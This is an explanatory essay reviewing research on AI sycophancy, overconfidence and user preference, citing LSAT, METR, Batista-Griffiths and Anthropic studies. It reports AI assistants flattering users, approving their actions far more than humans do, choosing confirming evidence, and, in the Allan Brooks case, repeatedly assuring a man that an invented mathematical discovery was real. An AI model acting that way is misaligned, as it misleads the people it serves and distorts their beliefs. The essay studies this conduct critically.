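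OpenAI's explanation of the withdrawn GPT-4o update is an example of this argument. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It had also lacked a test for sycophancy, though Turley says it now runs one on every new model. But Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and a critic will ask why OpenAI still had none three years later. Companies tend to measure first what they care about most, and OpenAI was already counting daily users in 2023.

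According to the *Sycophancy* notes, Edwin Chen, founder of the data-labelling company Surge AI, complains that visitors to the public leaderboard LLM Arena skim two answers for a couple of seconds and vote for the flashier one. He says AI companies respond by training models to write longer answers with more bold text and emojis, even if the models then make more things up, because a high ranking helps the companies sell to businesses. If Chen is right, the leaderboard also weakens the argument from discipline, because even careful corporate buyers are choosing partly by votes that strangers cast after a quick skim.

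Chen once spent half an hour with Claude improving an email that was already fine. He thinks an assistant built for productivity would have told him to send it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the company never measured the time users waste or measured it and liked the result.

### What each view predicts

The three explanations lead to different expectations on four points.

| Disputed point | Companies profit from flattery | People return because the product helps | Sycophancy is a measurement fault |
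|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | AI raises felt competence more than actual competence, especially where users can't check the result | The two rise together, so the confidence gap stays about the same or shrinks | The gap depends on how a model was trained, and better feedback narrows it |
| User preference | People prefer flattering answers and return for more of them | People may enjoy flattery, but over months they stay with the assistant that gets things right | People rate flattery highly at once and lower after they see how things turned out |
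| Path from metrics to models | When usage figures conflict with warnings about flattery, the figures usually win | Companies accept fewer visits when users are better off | Flattery follows errors in the reward signals, and goes away for good once engineers correct them |
| Revenue source | Flattery appears wherever return visits bring in money, including subscriptions | Subscriptions and business contracts favour candour | Companies that train in similar ways get similar flattery, however they earn their money |

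Turley's first evidence on the third point was encouraging. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, and days after its release he told Heath that usage was growing well. But by October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

The critics and those who blame measurement both expect users to like flattery, so finding that they do would not show which side is right. The two sides disagree about what a company does once it has found the fault, has a test that detects it, and learns that fixing it will mean losing some daily users.

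## Whether AI makes people feel more capable than they are

Critics expect AI to raise people's opinion of their work more than it improves the work, while defenders expect the two to rise together. Testing this requires comparing people's estimates of their own scores with their actual scores, both for people using AI and for people working without it, and few experiments have collected all of this data.

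### Guesses and scores on a law school test

The best-known experiment, by a team led by Aalto University in Finland, is reported in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each question appeared next to a chat window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message before they answered. At the end they guessed how many questions they had got right. On average, they guessed 16.5 and scored 13.0.

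The AI improved their results. In an earlier study, 3,543 people answered the same questions alone and averaged about 9.5. But GPT-4o averaged 13.7 on its own, so its users did slightly worse than they would have by copying every answer.

The university announced the work under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, and most coverage repeated the claim. The team's second experiment doesn't support that wording. It had 452 participants, some of whom had GPT-4o, and the researchers promised everyone a bonus for guessing their score accurately.

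| Group | Average guess | Average score | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 16.5 | 13.0 | +3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 17.1 | 13.3 | +3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | +3.9 |

People overestimated their scores by just under four marks with or without the AI. The AI raised the average guess by 3.5 marks and the average score by 3.6, as the defenders would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers dropped 43 people from the unaided group, mostly for rushing, and only five from the AI group. In the first experiment, their statistical model had put AI users' bias at about twice that of the earlier sample, but that sample was not offered a bonus. In the second experiment, the model showed no clear difference between the two groups' biases.

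Some less noticed answers from the first experiment help explain the overestimate. Participants thought GPT-4o alone would get 17.7 questions right, about four more than it did. Fernandes and colleagues also asked how many questions people could have solved without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test, so forty minutes of getting answers from a chatbot had not made participants think they were better at logic. They overrated the tool, and therefore overestimated their own scores when using it. That counts against the idea that people quickly take credit for an AI's work, at least when its contribution is visible in a window beside the question. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of an office worker who has spent three months presenting AI-written slides as his own.

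The finding on AI literacy also got a lot of attention. Robin Welsch, the professor who led the work, said in Aalto University's announcement that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants had rated their own knowledge of AI on a questionnaire, and those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Practical skill with AI tools had no reliable link to overestimation in either experiment. Since these were self-ratings, the correlation may arise partly because people who overrate themselves on one measure also do so on another.

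In *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) reported that strong and weak performers inflated their scores by similar amounts, which would depart from the usual Dunning-Kruger effect, where the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. But in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 marks and the highest by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues base their claim that the effect disappeared on their model's estimate of the random error in people's self-knowledge. They allow that the AI may have made everyone about equally skilled and left them just as unaware.

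### Effort saved

People can also be wrong about how much an AI speeds them up. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The efficiency-gain illusion* with small tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a typo or naming an Olympic medallist. Their three studies, with 2,691 US adults and GPT-4o, were all preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data.

In the main study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, AI users were ten seconds slower. Predictions for unaided work were close (99 seconds predicted, 94 actual), so people misjudged only how fast the work would go with AI. In another study, people could choose whether to use AI, and they used it on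 47% of tasks, although a separate sample had said they would use it on 33%.

Using the AI did not correct the illusion. In the third study, people who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, though they measured only a few minutes of it.

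One plausible but unproven explanation is that people mistake saved effort for saved time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment with 1,237 people, in which GPT-4o made tasks feel easier by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale but left the average time unchanged. However, the people who overestimated the time savings hadn't done the tasks, so any feeling of ease must have come from earlier experience with AI. And in the study where people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't.

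Professionals have made a larger mistake of the same kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%.

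The developers' estimate barely changed between the beginning and the end, which suggests that they relied more on their existing beliefs about AI than on what they noticed while working. This is also a problem for the effort explanation, because they held most of the belief before the AI had saved them any effort. Economists and machine learning experts had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

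The slowdown itself has not lasted. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet (Platformer, *The AI productivity paradox*). One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that by the time the results came out, it was already much harder to believe AI was slowing anyone down. When METR (2026) repeated the study with tools from late 2025, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were liable to drop out of the comparison.

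A developer who claimed a 20% speedup in early 2025 was therefore badly wrong, while one who claimed the same a year later may have been about right, so developers' sense of their speedup was no guide to the real one. METR is still wary of self-reports. In its write-up of a survey on AI use from May 2026, it warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026). Disagreement within companies supports this caution. In a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers described by Platformer, more than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of ordinary employees put the saving at two hours or less. The two groups may have been using AI for different work, but nobody had timed either of them.

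### Fluent output taken for understanding

People readily mistake the ease of following a clear explanation for the ability to produce it. Dolan reports that the Aalto researchers considered this as a reason for their participants' overconfidence. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies the idea to AI tutors. It draws on older research into memory and study habits to argue that students will give high ratings to smooth conversation and instant answers, which spare them the struggle they would have learned from.

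Another Aalto experiment offers a fairly direct test. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT questions and an assistant that presented its answers in one of three ways. One group saw only the answer, a second saw the answer with a short summary of the model's reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

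| What the assistant showed | Average guess (of 10) | Average score | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.9 | 6.2 | +1.7 |
| Answer with summary | 8.1 | 6.1 | +2.0 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 7.9 | 5.5 | +2.4 |

Participants' guesses about their own scores hardly differed between the groups, which suggests that reading fluent reasoning did not make people feel much cleverer. The gap between guessed and actual scores was widest in the third group because its members made similar guesses but scored lower. That group also used the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, while the others used GPT-5. The summaries did make people trust and enjoy the assistant more. Participants who enjoyed it more also tended to overestimate their scores by more. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fluency raised people's estimates, but it could equally be that people enjoyed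 the assistant more because they thought they were doing well.

The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether AI caused the overestimate. The researchers also picked questions on which both models would get exactly five out of ten. The results therefore show how people judge themselves when the AI is wrong half the time, but not how often people are in that situation.

Fluency should matter more when someone is trying to learn, because what counts then is how well they would do alone. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised maths with ChatGPT did 48% better than others, then 17% worse in an exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the students who had practised with unrestricted access didn't recognise the decline. This is the clearest example of the pattern critics describe.

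Anthropic's own experiment found a similar effect on ability. In early 2026 its researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares experiments of this kind, reports that engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings showed that those who used the AI to help them understand the code kept most of the learning, while those who handed it the work did not. The engineers chose their own approach, though, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. A low quiz score is also not enough to show a confidence gap, because an engineer may know that she skipped the learning to get the job done and be content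 with that choice.

The same comparison includes a set of trials with 1,222 participants. AI help improved people's immediate results but lowered their scores by about 0.42 standard deviations when they later worked without it. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

Other results contradict these. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a supervised experiment in which students studied with or without AI and then took a test with AI forbidden. Those who had studied with AI scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and some of the advantage remained a week later. Their assessment of their own knowledge did not rise, so if anything AI had made them better than they realised. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted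 to it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an experiment with 704 people, who on average underestimated their scores on a final test. Those who had practised with AI estimated their scores no less accurately than those who hadn't.

Fluent help can leave people less able than they think, as with the maths students, but it doesn't always. The effect seems to depend a great deal on what they ask for. A student who pastes in the question may never find out that she couldn't have answered it, whereas asking why an answer is right means she has to follow the explanation.

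### Praise and agreement

None of the results so far depends on the assistant being flattering, so critics who treat flattery as the whole problem are missing a good part of it. GPT-4o's users would have overrated it on the LSAT even if it had been curt with them, and answering a sum like 27 plus 56 gives an assistant little opportunity to flatter. If AI companies removed all sycophancy, people would probably still overestimate the time they save and some students would still do worse in their exams.

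Flattery itself affects how people rate themselves. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people across three experiments discussed political topics with chatbots that used several language models. Some chatbots validated whatever the participant thought and others disagreed. After a short conversation with a validating chatbot, people held more extreme views, were more certain of them, and rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

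A chat about politics doesn't make anyone more intelligent, so this is a change in felt competence alone. But Rathje and colleagues didn't measure intelligence or empathy, so they can show that people's opinion of themselves rose but not how far it was from the truth. They also didn't check how long the effect lasted, which matters because a boost that fades within minutes would do little harm.

Their third experiment separated the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts from those of its validation. According to PsyPost, the one-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain, while the validation was why they enjoyed the conversation. A company could therefore remove the validation and still leave most of the overconfidence in place.

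Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how one-sided facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, a person tells a chatbot their guess about how something works and gets back a new piece of evidence. The evidence is true, but the chatbot chose it to fit the guess. The person doesn't know this and treats the evidence as a fair sample.

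In an invented example, a player is trying to work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. She thinks two rules are equally likely: a broad one, which is correct and allows 100 sequences, and a narrow one, which allows only ten of those. She tells the chatbot that she favours the narrow rule, and it gives her a sequence that fits that rule. The chance of seeing that sequence was 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one, so by Bayes' rule her confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 91%. After a second such example it is 99%. She has made no error of logic and both examples were genuine, but she is now almost sure of something false. A chatbot that picked at random from the 100 permitted sequences would have had a 90% chance of ruling out the narrow rule with its first example.

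Now take a crowd of players who start from the same position, half of whom tell the chatbot they favour the narrow rule and half the broad one. The first half end up 91% confident in the narrow rule. Players in the other half get an example that fits the broad rule. Nine in ten of them see a sequence that the narrow rule forbids, so their confidence in it falls to zero, and the tenth happens to see one that fits both and rises to 91%. The crowd's average confidence in the narrow rule is 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91, which comes to 50%, where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general:

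E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what people knew at first, d₁ is the example the chatbot supplies, and E is the average over the guesses people make and the examples they get. As a group, people have learned nothing about which rule is right, but almost everyone has become more certain of something.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In puzzles like this, most people first think of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers gave the model different instructions for different groups.

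| How the assistant chose its examples | Share who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary model, which had no instruction to please anyone, did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People using the ordinary model became slightly more confident, and about 6% of them found the rule. A fifth group used an assistant that was told to praise them enthusiastically but not which examples to choose. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise evidently wasn't what kept people from finding it.

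The experiment was limited to an abstract puzzle that took about five minutes, with nothing at stake. The difference in discovery between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could have been chance, but the difference in confidence was too large for that. Everyone worked with an assistant, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.1 was worse than no help. It is also unclear why the model behaved as it did. It may have learned in training that agreement pleases people, or it may have taken a stated guess as a request for an example that fitted it, which is reasonable if the person wants an example but unhelpful if they want to know whether the guess is right.

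The people who saw random sequences learned the most but had the least pleasant time. Their confidence fell by 57 points, and 16.1% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess. A product manager looking at those completion figures would conclude that the assistant whose examples fitted people's guesses was better.

Agreement doesn't always have this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann found that confidence and accuracy rose together when people consulted a chatbot about a decision. Their chatbot also gave people information they didn't have, whereas in the number puzzle the only useful information was what the guess left out.

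### Allan Brooks

In one extreme case, a man came to believe over three weeks that he and ChatGPT had built a revolutionary theory of numbers. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto and had not finished high school, began in May 2025 by asking ChatGPT to explain pi. He made a casual remark about how mathematicians model the world, and ChatGPT told him it was insightful. They developed the theory over the next 300 hours or so. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects internet payments, and he wrote to government agencies to warn them. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who reported the story in *The New York Times* that August, had the whole transcript, in which Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

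Brooks was skeptical enough to ask ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but each time it assured him that the discovery was real. He stopped believing it because of a second opinion from Google's Gemini, which put the chance that his theory was true at close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it admitted that the discovery wasn't real.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran automated checks on 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with him, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the chatbot supplies only true evidence, whereas ChatGPT also made up results. But the loop is similar, because Brooks kept testing his belief against a source that started from that belief. His 50 checks therefore gave him almost no evidence, although each felt to him like a new piece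 of it.

One man's transcript can't show how common this is, and most people who ask about pi just get an explanation of it. But other companies' models could respond similarly. When Hill and Freedman gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both continued it in much the same way. Gemini had responded sceptically when Brooks first consulted it without that history, so the length of the conversation may have mattered more than which company's model he was using.

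### Which results depend on old models

All the models in these experiments now have successors, and the results don't all age in the same way.

The LSAT figures will probably become outdated soonest. GPT-4o got about a third of the questions wrong, and its users guessed they had done better than that. If a newer model answered 19 of the 20 correctly and people still guessed 17, they would be underestimating their scores. The overconfidence would reappear on harder questions that the new model gets wrong, and Fernandes and colleagues had to look for such questions when they moved to GPT-5. METR measured its slowdown in early 2025, but its finding that developers couldn't tell a slowdown from a speedup is about developers, so a new model wouldn't directly change it.

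The illusion about small tasks depends much less on GPT-4o. Participants spent about 49 seconds writing their request and 38 seconds dealing with the reply, while the model took under three seconds in the companion experiment. A smarter or faster model would save almost none of the participants' time as long as people have to type a question and read the answer. The exam losses may not fade with better models either. A student who has AI do her homework doesn't learn more when the answers are perfect, and she has fewer mistakes to alert her to the problem.

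Batista and Griffiths used GPT-5.1, one of the more recent models. OpenAI released it after withdrawing its most flattering update and, by Turley's account, beginning to test each new model for sycophancy. People still found the right rule about a fifth as often with GPT-5.1 as with random examples.

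## Whether users prefer assistants that agree with them

People say they want AI to be truthful. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Experiments with actual assistants have produced conflicting results. In some, people favoured the assistant that took their side, while in others extra flattery left an assistant's ratings unchanged or slightly lowered them. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers compared the flattering assistant with, especially whether the alternative was more or less agreeable than the assistants people ordinarily use.

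### How agreeable ordinary assistants are

Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers approved of the asker's actions in 39% of cases, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference is 48 points, so the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. A relative increase of 49% would have put them at only 58%.

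The other two sets of prompts don't allow a relative figure. One consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the author in 51% of them. The other contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and the models' approval rate was 47%. The 49 is probably the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7.

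The approval rate also excludes the many replies that were neutral or simply answered the question. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that openly approved or disapproved, which left a median of 885 per model on the advice requests. When they instead counted open approvals as a share of all replies, two of the smaller models, from Qwen and Mistral, approved less often than people did, while the rest still approved more often.

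Ordinary assistants also lean towards the user's view on other measures. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini opinion questions with two possible answers, along with the user's own view. With no special instructions, the model picked the user's answer 72% to 80% of the time, compared with the 50% average expected from a model that ignored the user. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the considerations that an ordinary chatbot raised supported what the participant already leaned towards.

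The other 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested also all gave more supporting than opposing considerations. The balance has shifted slightly further toward support since 2024, though this may be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to reach the level of a chatbot that the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic.

### When the alternative is less agreeable

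Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from Reddit and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who got the supportive replies were more convinced that they had been right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. They liked the supportive assistant better, rating its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusting it 6% to 9% more, and rating their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

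These percentages depend heavily on what the supportive chatbot was compared with. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed the unsupportive chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They also gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without that instruction, and both approved of users at rates close to the supportive chatbot's. The experiment therefore compared something like the ordinary product with one that criticized users. It had no neutral version, though the researchers report that people often read neutral replies as approval.

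Naveed and Fain wrote instructions for three versions of GPT-5.4-mini and left a fourth with its default behaviour. The "objective" version had to stay respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" version looked for reasons why the user might be right and disagreed only gently. The "hard-sycophantic" version put agreement ahead of the facts. All four scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test, but their scores differed widely on a test in which the questioner kept arguing for a wrong answer.

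Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The questions were about stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
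| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version was the best at keeping to correct answers but got the worst ratings, and people trusted it about half a point less than the default. Naveed and Fain point out that accuracy and ratings came from different tasks, so this doesn't mean that people preferred wrong answers. A debate about the four-day week has no correct answer, so participants had to put up with the objective version's disagreement without getting answers they could recognise as more accurate. They might have minded the disagreement less with a tax form, where answers can be checked.

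Naveed and Fain also cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply separately from its approval. A warm, human-like style made no reliable difference to people's ratings of quality or their wish to return, but approval did. Teaching an assistant to disagree more nicely may therefore win back less goodwill than its designers hope.

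The most direct test of choice comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Five hundred people described a personal situation, exchanged a few messages with each of three unlabelled assistants, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The assistant that affirmed their views was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance, over a neutral assistant and one that questioned their reasoning. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

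Here too the alternatives were less agreeable than an ordinary assistant, which was not one of the options. The researchers made the neutral assistant by having GPT-4o remove any validating language from its ordinary replies. A majority chose affirmation, but 45% preferred an assistant that didn't take their side.

### When the alternative is more agreeable

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the effect of adding sycophancy to an ordinary chatbot. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that earlier researchers had assembled. Participants decided, for example, how to split money between savings and shares, how much to give a stranger, and how much tax an imaginary person owed. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, to talk for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot first, or to talk with one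 that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The extra instruction raised the share of the chatbot's considerations that supported the participant from 62% to 77%, and made the chatbot more flattering in all 30 tasks. Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. After each chat, they also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. About 65% said yes overall. The rate was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, but that difference could be due to chance.

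The differences are tiny. The experiment also varied the underlying model, which affected participants' ratings more than extra flattery did. GPT-5.2 scored more than 5 points higher than the older GPT-4o on the question about using the same chatbot again, and 0.18 points higher on usefulness. Defenders of the industry would expect the model to matter more, although the newer one may also have had a more likeable manner.

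Naveed and Fain similarly found that users did not rate either of their sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. With about 50 people per version, they could have missed a small gain, especially since the default already averaged 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.3 for trust. The default was also already quite sycophantic. When users said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 90% for the hard-sycophantic version.

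### Choices that moved away from first leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly studied how chatbots affected people's decisions, and the result surprised most experts. In each task they compared people who leaned towards a high answer, such as giving a lot to a stranger, with people who leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot favoured whichever side a person leaned towards, but after people talked to it, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations (about a fifth) smaller. People who leaned high came down by 0.11 and people who leaned low went up by 0.10.

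The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened by an amount close to statistically significant in only one, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann had also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. Only six of the researchers predicted both that it would do the opposite and that extra sycophancy would weaken the effect.

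Their explanation is that one-sided advice can still tell people something new. Someone who leans towards giving generously has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so one objection she had missed may count for more than three arguments she knew. The researchers' finding that accuracy improved on tasks with a right answer supports this. So does the fact that the share of supporting arguments predicted changes in people's choices better than the amount of flattery did.

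After people talked with the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about as wide as it was without any AI. This chatbot also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not reliable in every analysis. Critics fear this combination of greater certainty and a smaller gain in accuracy, but it appeared only with a chatbot more sycophantic than any of the 54 models on the market, and participants showed no desire for more sycophancy.

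This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants came away more convinced that they were right, and Rathje and colleagues, who found more extreme views after political chats with a validating chatbot. Part of the explanation is again that the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues had no group that went without AI. Their 25% is the difference between participants the AI supported and those it criticized, and some of it may come from the criticized participants starting to doubt themselves.

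The tasks also differed. A chatbot can easily give useful help to someone working out a tax bill, and the person's self-image doesn't depend on the answer. Someone who has quarreled with a sister probably most needs to hear how the sister sees it, and Cheng and colleagues found that the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same narrowing in their moral tasks as in the rest. But those tasks involved things like sharing a few dollars with strangers, and the researchers acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on subjects tied to identity or ego.

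The participants were also more eager to consult the chatbot about tasks with a right answer than about moral ones. If people behave the same way outside the experiment, they mostly seek advice where it helps them. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, so frequent use didn't seem to make people easier to mislead.

### What people say and what they do

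Most of the evidence that users prefer assistants that agree with them, including Cheng and colleagues' figure for how likely participants were to return, consists of stated intentions, which people don't have to act on. The participants who chose among three assistants lost nothing by choosing badly. Conlon and Schwardmann gave the choice consequences. For a random 1% of participants, one of their answers determined which chatbot they got in a later conversation.

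The incentive was real but very weak, a 1% chance of affecting one short chat. It also can't explain why the studies disagree. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people favoured the ordinary chatbot both in ratings that had no consequences and in choices that did. If the incentive had changed which chatbot people favoured, the two measures should have differed.

Two of the studies recorded behaviour that resembles engagement or retention, and flattery didn't clearly increase either. Naveed and Fain's participants could send up to seven messages in each discussion. They averaged 3.6 exchanges with the objective version, 3.4 with the default and 3.3 with the hard-sycophantic one, but chance could explain these differences. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment in which 84% of the people assigned to an assistant completed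 all twelve sessions. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the sycophantic assistant, the neutral one and the one that challenged people. But the researchers paid everyone and added a $10 bonus for finishing, which could hide a moderate effect on people's willingness to return.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to search 1.5 million conversations between Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and people using it for their own purposes. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or that users handed over to Claude moral judgements or personal decisions that were properly theirs. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to create false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions.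 The most common route to false beliefs was sycophantic validation, such as replying "CONFIRMED" to a user's theory that someone was persecuting them.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area. This is the strongest sign in the five studies that people outside a laboratory approve of being told what they want to hear.

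This is only a correlation. Users who give ratings may differ from those who don't, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to her ex-boyfriend may give a thumbs up because the message is well written, and nobody knows how she would have rated a reply that first asked whether she wanted to send it. Sharma and colleagues note that if people had found such conversations obviously unpleasant, the ratings should have shown it, so the more modest conclusion that they didn't seems safe.

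Training a model directly on ratings like these could teach it to disempower people. To test whether Anthropic's training would do so, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which scores replies by how well they match what people are likely to prefer. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the one that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage behaviour that users' own ratings seemed to favour.

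### Preferences over time

If sycophancy is a measurement fault, people should rate flattery highly at first and lower once they see how things turn out. Anthropic's data partly support this. Some users had evidently sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and wished they hadn't. "It wasn't me," one wrote. Users gave a thumbs up much less often than average to conversations with signs that they had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its moral judgement, against their own values.

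But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got a thumbs up more often than average, even though some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people because of that belief. They appear not to have noticed that anything had gone wrong. This fits the earlier numerical example, in which flattery worked as long as users noticed few enough of the missed mistakes.

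Part of the contrast comes from the method. The researchers identified harmful actions and judgements partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The lower ratings therefore don't show how many of the people who followed poor advice came to regret it.

The three-week experiment assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it twelve times. The researchers chose topics where the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

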